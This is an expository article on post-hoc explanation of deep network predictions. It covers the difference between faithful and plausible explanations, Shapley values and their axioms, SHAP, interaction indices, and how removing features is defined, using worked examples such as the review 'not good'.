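# Post-hoc explanation of deep network predictions: Shapley attribution and natural-language rationales

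## What post-hoc explanations are and what makes one faithful

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained neural network gave a particular output, made without redesigning the network to be interpretable. People ask for these explanations because a deep network passes its input through a long chain of non-linear functions, producing many numbers that people can't read as reasons. The demand is strongest where the output affects someone's medical treatment, credit or liberty. For language and vision models, the explanation is usually either a set of scores for the parts of the input or a sentence of reasons.

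Suppose a network that sorts reviews into positive and negative labels the review "not good" as negative with a probability of 0.90. With both words hidden, it gives "negative" a probability of 0.50. One way to explain the prediction is an attribution, which assigns a number to each part of the input. Shapley values are attributions that average a word's effect over the different sets of words that might accompany it. Here they are +0.55 for "not" and −0.15 for "good". A positive value means that the word pushed the output towards "negative", and the two values add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.90 and 0.50. Another way to explain the prediction is a rationale, a free-text statement of the reason, such as "The review is negative because 'not' reverses the praise in 'good'." A rationale written by the network that made the prediction is called a self-explanation.

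The term "post-hoc" has a narrower and a wider sense. The doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) reserves it for external methods that explain a trained network without changing it, and calls networks that generate their own explanations "self-explanatory". In the wider sense, a language model's explanation of itself is also post-hoc, because the model has not been rebuilt so that people can follow its computation.

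The designers of an interpretable network, by contrast, constrain its form from the start so that people can follow it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models because they provide explanations that are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that inherent interpretability is a claim that also needs testing. They cite attention weights, which some researchers treated as a built-in explanation until others questioned that view.

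### Inputs, outputs and two tasks

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many vision networks divide an image into a grid of small square patches and process each patch much as a language model processes a token. Explanation methods for images have also used superpixels, which are groups of pixels that share characteristics such as intensity or position. An attribution gives one number to each part of the input, so it requires some such division.

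On the output side, a classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

In the example, logits of 2.2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive" give "negative" a probability of 0.90. A language model converts logits to probabilities in the same way, with every token in its vocabulary as a class. Attribution methods divide up a single number, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes as the confidence or logit for one class or token.

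The choice between explaining a logit and explaining a probability matters because a word can look important on one scale and negligible on the other. If the only rival class has a logit of 0, raising a logit from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 5 lifts the probability only from 0.98 to 0.99. The class to explain is also a choice. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, usually explain the class that the model predicted, but their method works for any class.

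Two tasks recur in research on explanations. In natural language inference, the network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. The correct label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither is true. In an example from Camburu's thesis, the premise "A woman is walking her dog in the park" entails "A person is in the park"; a suitable rationale would mention that a woman is a person and that walking in the park means being there. The hypothesis "The park is empty" would contradict the same premise, and "The woman is on her way home" would be neutral. In visual question answering, the network receives an image and a question about it, such as "What colour is the umbrella?", and returns an answer. An attribution for this task can cover both image patches and question words.

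### Convincing and false

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the network's output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many authors conflate the two. They illustrate the danger with a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case.

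Rudin describes how such a case could happen. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a simple rule based on race could reproduce such a model's predictions fairly accurately. A defendant given this rule as an explanation would be told, falsely, that race caused the prediction. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool widely used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

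Heat maps for images can be persuasive in the same way. Rudin reproduces two for one photograph of a Siberian husky, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first would probably find it persuasive, and most demonstrations of such methods show only the map for the correct class.

Problems with rationales can start in training. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) examines an earlier system that names a bird's species and then writes a sentence to justify the name. For a photograph of a pigeon guillemot, the system cited an "orange beak", although the beak is black. Its training had rewarded sentences that mention traits typical of the species, so it could cite a trait based on the predicted label even if the image didn't show it. When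 the researchers checked 100 random test images, 79% of the attributes in sentences selected for fluency alone matched the picture. Selecting sentences with a second network, trained to check phrases against image regions, raised the figure to 85%.

Strictly, the orange beak is an error about the bird, and Camburu's thesis distinguishes this kind of correctness from faithfulness. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. Camburu describes hospital data in which pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because doctors had treated them faster and more attentively. A network trained on these data could learn that asthma lowers the risk. A faithful explanation would then cite asthma as a protective factor, which any doctor would find implausible. It would still be more useful than a plausible but unfaithful explanation, because it would expose a dangerous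 model.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe the self-explanations of today's language models as highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness. They cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Their doubts about faithfulness are partly theoretical: a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how the answer arose, and asking for an explanation may itself change the answer. These are reasons for suspicion, but they do not settle whether any given self-explanation is false.

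### Testing without a ground truth

Researchers can measure plausibility directly by asking people to rate explanations, or by comparing them with explanations that people have written. Faithfulness has no comparable reference, because there is no correct account of the network's computation at a level that people can understand. Every weight and activation may be open to inspection, and the full chain of functions would be a kind of explanation, but Camburu remarks that it would be of no use to a human. Human judges cannot supply the account either, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation if they understood the model.

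*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "ground truth" for the words that annotators highlighted as justifying a label. The term can mislead, because when researchers score an attribution against those words, they measure its agreement with people rather than its faithfulness to the network. If a network reached the right label through some quirk of the data, a faithful attribution would score low, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the annotators' words would score high.

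A prediction may have more than one correct explanation, even when we know exactly how the model works. Camburu imagines a program that scores film reviews by the first rule that applies: 0.9 if the text contains "very good", 0.7 if it contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" gets 0.7. One can argue that only "nice" mattered, because that rule produced the score, or that "good" mattered too, because the score would still have been 0.6 without "nice". Shapley values are consistent with the second view, giving 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", while a method that looks for the smallest set of words sufficient for the prediction returns "nice" alone. Both describe the program accurately, so a test that counts only one of these answers as correct will penalize a method that gives the other.

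Every test of faithfulness therefore uses something observable in place of the decision process, most commonly how the output changes when the input changes. In the "not good" example, suppose the network gives "negative" a probability of 0.10 for "good" alone and 0.80 for "not" alone. Deleting "not" then lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, while deleting "good" lowers it only to 0.80. An attribution that ranks "not" first passes this test, which researchers call erasure.

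Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use, none of which they endorse outright. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method fails if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. Rudin's race-based rule is a counterexample because it reproduces another model's predictions from different inputs. The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Erasure relies on this last assumption, which "not good" violates. On its own, "good" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.50 to 0.10, but after "not" it raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.90. The two words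 interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Current language models fit these assumptions even less well. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that removing a comma may change the answer. A model may also still predict a sentiment after a researcher deletes every word that expresses one. The researcher cannot tell from the output alone whether this result counts against an explanation that cited those words, or whether the model fell back on what it had learned in training once the input no longer made sense.

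Substitute measures of faithfulness can also disagree. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) trained models to score better on particular measures of faithfulness for chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Gains on one measure did not consistently carry over to others, which suggests that each captures a different property.

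Helpfulness to users is also a poor substitute for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

Rudin agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that no simplified explanation can match a complex model everywhere. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such an explanation, because one that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it is too easy to call a method unfaithful, since a counterexample can always be found, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Rudin's argument is strongest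 for structured data with meaningful features, where simple models often predict as well as complex ones. For large language and vision models, it is more practical to ask about the degree of faithfulness, though the answer still depends on the substitute that the tester chose.

### Two lines of descent

Shapley attribution comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to assess a game from the position of each player. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central solution concept of the field. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) dates its use for explaining a model's errors to 2001 and for explaining predictions to 2009. Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed the flaw in this with the expression "1 OR 1". The result is still certain to be 1 when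 either value is hidden, so each looks irrelevant, but hiding both lowers the chance of a 1 to 3/4. Their method considers every subset and credits each value with 1/8, half of the lost 1/4. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature, and that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties they considered desirable. They named their version SHAP.

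Natural-language rationales for deep networks grew out of image captioning. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built the bird system that later produced the orange beak example. They believed it was the first to explain a deep vision network's classifications in natural language. A caption that mentions a white neck and a black back fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, so their system had to name features that distinguish the species, such as the grebe's red eye. They aimed for "justification", an account of how the visual evidence fits the output, not "introspection", an account of how the network arrived at it. Image captions also supplied the premises for SNLI, the main inference dataset. *NILE* (2020) reports that crowd workers wrote hypotheses for these captions under each of three labels, producing about 570,000 pairs. Camburu,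 Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, added human-written explanations to the pairs and trained networks to generate their own. Current language models write self-explanations on request.

Camburu's thesis covers both kinds of explanation and suggests checking a network's rationale against the attribution that an external method gives for the same prediction. The external method may be less prone to the biases that affect the network's own account. But it may also be unfaithful, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence of faithfulness until someone had tested the attribution method.

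## The Shapley value and its axioms

The Shapley value is defined for cooperative games, in which players achieve something together and want to know how much of it to attribute to each player. A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players, $N$, and a value function, $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and $N$ itself. To explain a network's prediction this way, researchers treat parts of the input as the players and usually define $v(S)$ as the network's output when only the parts in $S$ are present.

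Take the review "not good" again, but with a network that returns a score, positive for praise and negative for criticism. Suppose the scores are

$$v(\text{none})=0,\quad v(\text{not})=-1,\quad v(\text{good})=3,\quad v(\text{not, good})=-2.$$

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in value when that player joins. "Good" contributes 3 if it joins first and −1 if it joins after "not", because the score then falls from −1 to −2. "Not" contributes −1 if it joins first and −5 if it joins second. A player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders of joining, so "not" receives (−1 − 5)/2 = −3 and "good" receives (3 − 1)/2 = +1. The two values add up to −2, the score of the whole review.

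With $d$ players there are $d!$ orders. If $P_i^\pi$ stands for the players who arrive before player $i$ in the order $\pi$, the Shapley value of $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\right]=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

The second form groups the orders in which the same coalition $S$ precedes $i$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, derive its weights by counting these orders. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the members of $S$ before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange everyone else after $i$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the resulting value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

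The +1 for "good" is easy to misread because the word lowers the score by 1 in the actual review, where "not" is present. The value is positive only because the average also includes a hypothetical review in which "good" stands alone and raises the score by 3.

If the review becomes "not good film", there are six orders instead of two. Suppose "film" never changes the score, whichever other words are present. It then contributes 0 in all six orders, and game theorists call such a player a dummy. "Not" still precedes "good" in half of the orders, so those two words keep their values of −3 and +1.

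### Four axioms and one solution

In the 1953 paper, which Cambridge University Press republished online as *A value for n-person games* (2009), Shapley arrived at this average by listing conditions, or axioms, that a value should meet. Most authors now give four:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the difference between the value of the full set and that of the empty set, $\sum_i\phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
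- Symmetry: if two players make the same contribution to every coalition that contains neither, they receive the same value. In symbols, if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every such $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the value of a coalition receives zero. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs, $\phi_i(\alpha v+\beta w)=\alpha\phi_i(v)+\beta\phi_i(w)$.

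Shapley proved that the average over orders of arrival is the only rule that satisfies these conditions for every game. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof of uniqueness, which relies on unanimity games, where a coalition is worth 1 if it includes every member of some fixed group $T$, and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are dummies and receive nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each of them receives $1/|T|$. Every other game with $v(\varnothing)=0$ is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity fixes its values too.

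In the example, the weights are −1 for the game that needs only "not", 3 for the game that needs only "good", and −4 for the game that needs both. "Not" receives −1 plus half of −4, for a total of −3. "Good" receives 3 plus the other half of −4, for a total of +1.

This argument relies on many imaginary games unrelated to the network under study, but *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that far fewer are enough. The axioms single out the Shapley value of a game even when they apply only to that game's subgames, in which some of the players are left out, and to sums and differences of these subgames. For a review, the subgames all use the same network and the same text, with different words deleted in each.

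### SHAP's additive model

Lundberg and Lee start from the form of the explanation instead. They write the sum of a base value and one number for each feature as an additive explanation model

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ of the input is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_0$ is the base value. For "not good" the model is $g(z)=0-3z_{\text{not}}+1z_{\text{good}}$.

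They ask for three properties. Local accuracy means that $g$ equals the network's output when every part of the actual input is present, which amounts to efficiency. Missingness means that a part absent from the original input has an attribution of zero, whereas the dummy axiom concerns words such as "film" that are present but have no effect. Consistency concerns two networks, $f$ and $f'$. If adding part $i$ raises the output of $f'$ by at least as much as it raises the output of $f$, whatever else is present, then $\phi_i$ must be at least as large for $f'$ as for $f$. Suppose retraining the network raises the contributions of "good" from 3 and −1 to 4 and 0. Its attribution may not fall below its original value of +1, and it rises to +2.

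Lundberg and Lee adapted their uniqueness theorem for these properties from a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young. Young also assumed symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee argued was redundant in their setting. A small counterexample shows that it is not. If "good" is always added before "not", and each word is credited with its contribution in that single order, "good" gets +3 and "not" gets −5. These credits add up to −2, and they are consistent because each is one marginal contribution, which cannot fall when all of that word's contributions rise. The theorem therefore needs symmetry as a further condition. SHAP values are unaffected because they satisfy symmetry.

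Local accuracy requires the additive model to match the network only on the complete input. For "not" alone, the additive model gives −3 where the network gives −1, and for "good" alone it gives 1 where the network gives 3. No other attributions for the two words would match the network on all three inputs, because an additive model that matched both single words would give 2 for "not good", where the network gives −2.

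### Interactions

The gap of −4 between these two figures is the interaction between the words. For two players $i$ and $j$ in the presence of a coalition $T$, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

With $T$ empty, this gives −2 + 1 − 3 + 0 = −4. A negative interaction means each word contributes less when the other is present. Here the contribution of "good" falls from 3 to −1, and that of "not" from −1 to −5. The Shapley values do not show the interaction separately because they include half of the −4 in each word's value.

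An interaction index reports such effects separately. In longer inputs $\Delta_{ij}v(T)$ can vary with $T$, so an index has to average it, and the four axioms no longer determine how. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compares the main proposals by the extra condition each uses to restore uniqueness.

The oldest of them, the Shapley interaction index of Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens, does not satisfy efficiency. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that its terms for single players are the Shapley values, which already add up to the full score, so any interaction terms are added on top of that total. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restored efficiency. When this index covers single words and pairs, a word's own term is its contribution when it arrives first. A pair's term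 is the average of $\Delta_{ij}v(T)$ over random orders, where $T$ is the set of words that arrive before both. Shapley values are also the additive model that comes closest to $v$ over all coalitions, under a particular weighting and with an exact match for the full and empty sets. Faith-Shap fits a model with pair terms in the same way.

| Index for "not good" | "not" | "good" | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
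| Shapley value | −3 | +1 | – | −2 |
| Shapley interaction index | −3 | +1 | −4 | −6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | +3 | −4 | −2 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | +3 | −4 | −2 |

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap differ when three or more players interact. Tsai and colleagues imagine a task for 11 people in which one person alone achieves nothing. A larger group achieves 1 unit per member, less 0.2 for every pair in it, so the full group achieves 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to define the payoff.

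A different game favours Shapley-Taylor. Three words each add 1 to a score, with a bonus of 6 if all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives 1 to each word and 2 to each pair. Faith-Shap gives 0 to each word and 3 to each pair, although each word adds 1 by itself. The better index depends on whether the single-word terms should describe words in isolation or help approximate the network's output on every coalition.

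Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a convolutional network that rates film reviews, and looked for word pairs with large interactions in 100 test examples. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction due to negation made up 0.778 of the total change in score. They suggest that a sentiment network needs fixing if the index shows no interaction between a negating word and the word it negates. Shapley values alone would not support this check, because many different interactions can produce the same Shapley values for the two words.

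### Fair division or understanding?

The axioms make good sense for people who share a profit, but only some of them are also reasons to trust an explanation.

The dummy axiom has the clearest connection to understanding, since attributing a prediction to an irrelevant word is misleading. But the axiom doesn't guarantee that a feature with a Shapley value of 0 has no effect. If "good" alone scored 1 instead of 3, its contributions would be 1 and −1 and its Shapley value would be 0, even though it changed the score in both orders. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's assurance that the contributions will reflect any effect a feature has on the output, and disputes that the size of a Shapley value tracks a feature's importance. The axiom may also fail to exclude some irrelevant features. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance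 Measures* (2025) considers value functions that measure how well a set of features predicts an outcome across a dataset. With these functions, a feature is guaranteed a value of 0 only if it is independent of the outcome and of every other feature, so an irrelevant feature can gain credit through correlation.

Symmetry resembles equal pay for equal work, but it is also justified for explanation. If two words have the same effect on $v$ in every coalition, $v$ gives no reason to rank one above the other. There may be reasons outside $v$, such as knowing that one feature causes another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a proposal to drop symmetry in that case and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

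Efficiency is the axiom that belongs most clearly to fair division, because a firm has to distribute all of its profit, whereas a sentiment score doesn't have to be divided among the input features. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why importance should be additive when features interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

Defenders of efficiency can partly answer this by noting that a fixed total gives the numbers a scale. Dhamdhere and colleagues show what can happen without one by applying the Shapley interaction index to a majority vote, where a coalition is worth 1 if it includes at least half of the players and 0 otherwise. As players join, the sum of the indices grows in magnitude without limit and keeps changing sign, although the amount to explain is always 1. Efficiency also lets a reader treat the values as an answer to "Why this output rather than the base value?" Kumar and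 colleagues note that people usually explain things by such contrasts, and that the base value is often an average output, which may not correspond to any real input. But a correct total does not show that the split is correct, since −3 and +1 add up to −2, as do −5 and +3.

Linearity seems at first to have little to do with fairness or understanding. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls its additive part "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. They also show that without linearity, a rule could give dummies zero and divide the total equally among the other features. "Not" and "good" would then receive −1 each. Such a rule would satisfy the other three axioms but give almost no information about the network. With linearity, the Shapley values of a linear model with independent features are $\beta_i(x_i-E[X_i])$, the coefficient times the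 feature's distance from its average, which is what most people would expect. Tsai and colleagues defend linearity by arguing that attributions should scale with the value function. Linearity also means that the attributions for the difference between two logits are the differences between their attributions. This does not carry over to probabilities, because softmax is not linear.

Shapley values become counterintuitive when a model multiplies its features. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that returns the product of its inputs, which are independent and have mean zero. Every input receives an equal share of the output, so inputs of 1 and 10 each get 5. This attribution satisfies all the axioms but does not reflect the difference in size between the inputs.

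Their deeper objection is to the averaging itself. Each marginal contribution measures a feature's effect in one context, such as what "good" does when "not" is present, while the Shapley value averages the effects across all contexts. People tend to select the contrasts that matter to them. Someone who wants to know why this review scored −2 probably cares about the −1 that "good" contributes after "not" rather than the +1.

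Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, take a more favourable view. They call the axioms "faithfulness principles" and see the uniqueness theorem as strong theoretical support for Shapley values. This overstates the case, because the axioms govern how $\phi$ depends on $v$, and $v$ records only the outputs for various coalitions. The theorem usefully rules out arbitrary ways of summarizing those outputs, but it cannot show that the outputs for altered inputs reveal how the network handled the original.

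Uniqueness also holds only for a fixed value function. Lundberg and Lee state their theorem for a given mapping from present and absent parts to actual inputs, and Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley attribution. Suppose a second researcher hides "not" by replacing it with a neutral word, and the network then scores "good" at 5 instead of 3. If the other scores stay the same, "not" receives −4 instead of −3, and "good" receives +2 instead of +1. Each pair of values is the only one that satisfies every axiom for its value function.

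## What it means to remove a word or an image region

Calculating Shapley values requires the network's output for every coalition, including those that leave out most of the input. But a network accepts only complete inputs. An image network has no way to represent a missing pixel. A language model can process a review with a word deleted, but the result is a different text with its own meaning. The explainer therefore has to choose a baseline, the reference input or data that replaces absent players.

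### Filling the gaps

Write $x_S$ for the parts of the input that are in the coalition $S$, and $\bar S$ for the absent players. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline $x'$, such as a black image or a row of neutral tokens:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a fixed baseline can tailor an explanation to the person who needs it. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could match the applicant's age and any other features they cannot change, so that all the attribution goes to features they can change. But a part of the input that equals its baseline value contributes nothing to any coalition, so with a black baseline, a bird's black feathers always receive 0, even if the network relied on them. Sarpong and Commey call an all-zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred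 or average image.

Marginal removal averages over other data instead:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

For an image, the explainer keeps the patches in $S$, fills the gaps with the corresponding patches of a random image from the dataset, runs the network, and averages the output over many random images. It draws the fillings independently of the patches it keeps. The Shapley values also depend on whether the fillings in each run all come from the same image. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two features, which are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Its average output is 0.5 if the two values come from the same data point, but 0.25 if they come from separate ones. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values must therefore add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

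Conditional removal averages only over data consistent with what is present:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

If only "not" is present in "not good", the explainer averages the network's output over reviews that also have "not" in that position. Exact matches are rare for long texts and for images. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value in the input is unique in the dataset, all features get equal credit, whatever the network computes. Once one feature is present, the only match is the input itself, so the first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders splits it equally. The explainer can accept near matches or train a generative model to fill in the missing features, but both add assumptions.

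Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional removal. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it by marginal removal, which is exact if the features are independent. They then approximated marginal removal by a fixed baseline of average values, which is exact if the model is also linear. Kumar and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in Lundberg and Lee's paper, therefore estimates a different value function from the one used to define SHAP values.

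Some language models are trained with a special mask token that stands in for hidden words, and an explainer can put this token in place of each word it removes. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the explainer can instead change the attention mask, which controls the positions each token can draw information from, to exclude the removed words. Both methods avoid having to choose a replacement word, but the output is informative only if the network has learned to handle missing words.

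A further option is to train a substitute model. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, train a second network $g$ to predict the first network's output from masked inputs:

$$\min_g\;\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_S\big[\big(f(x)-g(x_S)\big)^2\big]$$

The best possible $g$ returns the average of $f$ over all data that agree with $x_S$, so $g$ can estimate conditional removal without generating any fillings. On images of handwritten digits, the substitute had a mean squared error of 0.012, against 0.026 for a generative model and 0.045 for marginal splices. The conditional average minimizes this error, so the splices were bound to do badly. The comparison with the generative model is more informative, and the substitute also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. However, each network needs its own substitute, and its errors carry over into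 the explanation.

### A feature and its copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how much the choice of how to remove a feature matters. A model returns its first feature, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. The second feature is always an exact copy of the first, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1.

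Marginal and conditional removal give different outputs only for the coalition that contains $x_2$ alone. Under marginal removal, the explainer draws $x_1$ at random, and the average output is 0.5. Under conditional removal, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so the output is 1. The table also includes a fixed baseline of (0, 0) for comparison.

| Removal | $v$(none) | $v(x_1)$ | $v(x_2)$ | $v$(both) | Value of $x_1$ | Value of $x_2$ |
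|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional removal gives half the credit to $x_2$, a feature that the model does not use. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which applies to $v$, because $x_2$ changes $v$ when it is added first. But it violates Sundararajan and Najmi's stricter version, which applies to the model itself and requires any feature the model does not use to receive 0.

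### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with a causal argument. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the model's numerical inputs. Real features may cause one another, but within the computer only the inputs cause the output. To find the effect of one input, an experimenter would set it to a chosen value and let the others vary as they normally do. The average output of this experiment is exactly the marginal value function, so many authors call that function "interventional", and computing it doesn't require knowing how the real features are related.

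In practice, conditional removal can make a model appear to use features it ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, yet conditional removal assigned non-zero attributions to all seven. If one of them had been a legally protected characteristic, an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the model used it.

Frye and colleagues raise the opposite danger, that marginal removal can hide discrimination. They trained a network to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for any change in output when the recorded sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data, so it must have made nearly the same predictions using other features. With marginal removal, its average attribution for sex over the dataset fell to zero, while conditional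 removal gave similar attributions for both networks. Frye and colleagues consider the conditional result correct, because two networks that behave alike on real data share the same bias.

Their argument relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg called the model assumption, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The copied feature shows the problem with this assumption. The models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ agree on all real data, and conditional removal gives each input 0.25 in both models, so the attribution cannot show which input the model reads. In the census case, the marginal value of zero correctly indicates that the network does not read the entry for sex, while the conditional value better indicates whether its output carries information about sex. An auditor may well care more about the second question, but its answer depends on the data as well as the network.

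A second experiment by Frye and colleagues gives stronger evidence against marginal removal. They generated data points with 20 features that nearly always agreed with one another, plus a few outliers whose first five features disagreed with the rest. A model detected the outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the five largest values. Marginal removal failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional removal failed far less often. The researchers traced the errors to splicing. Combining two normal points often produces an outlier, so the marginal averages included many outlier detections that the splicing had caused. This finding counts against marginal removal even if one objects that the test is about why a point is unusual rather than how the model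 detected it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are the right choice in general. In one example, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in that order. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is the change in output from setting a feature to its average.

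Chen and colleagues' other example uses measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional removal spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal removal did. A scientist looking for genes to test would want this, since the model is only a means of learning about the disease. However, marginal removal also did well when they fitted a different linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. This approach took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for conditional removal took six hours.

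Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most explanations. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting in which people use it, making the model's effects on real populations harder to assess. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead credits a feature with its total effect on the prediction, including any effect through other features that it causes. For $f=x_1$, the credit then depends on which feature is the copy. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the values are 0.5 and 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are 0.25 and 0.25. This settles the dispute where the causal relations are known, but no one knows them for the words of a review or the patches of a photograph.

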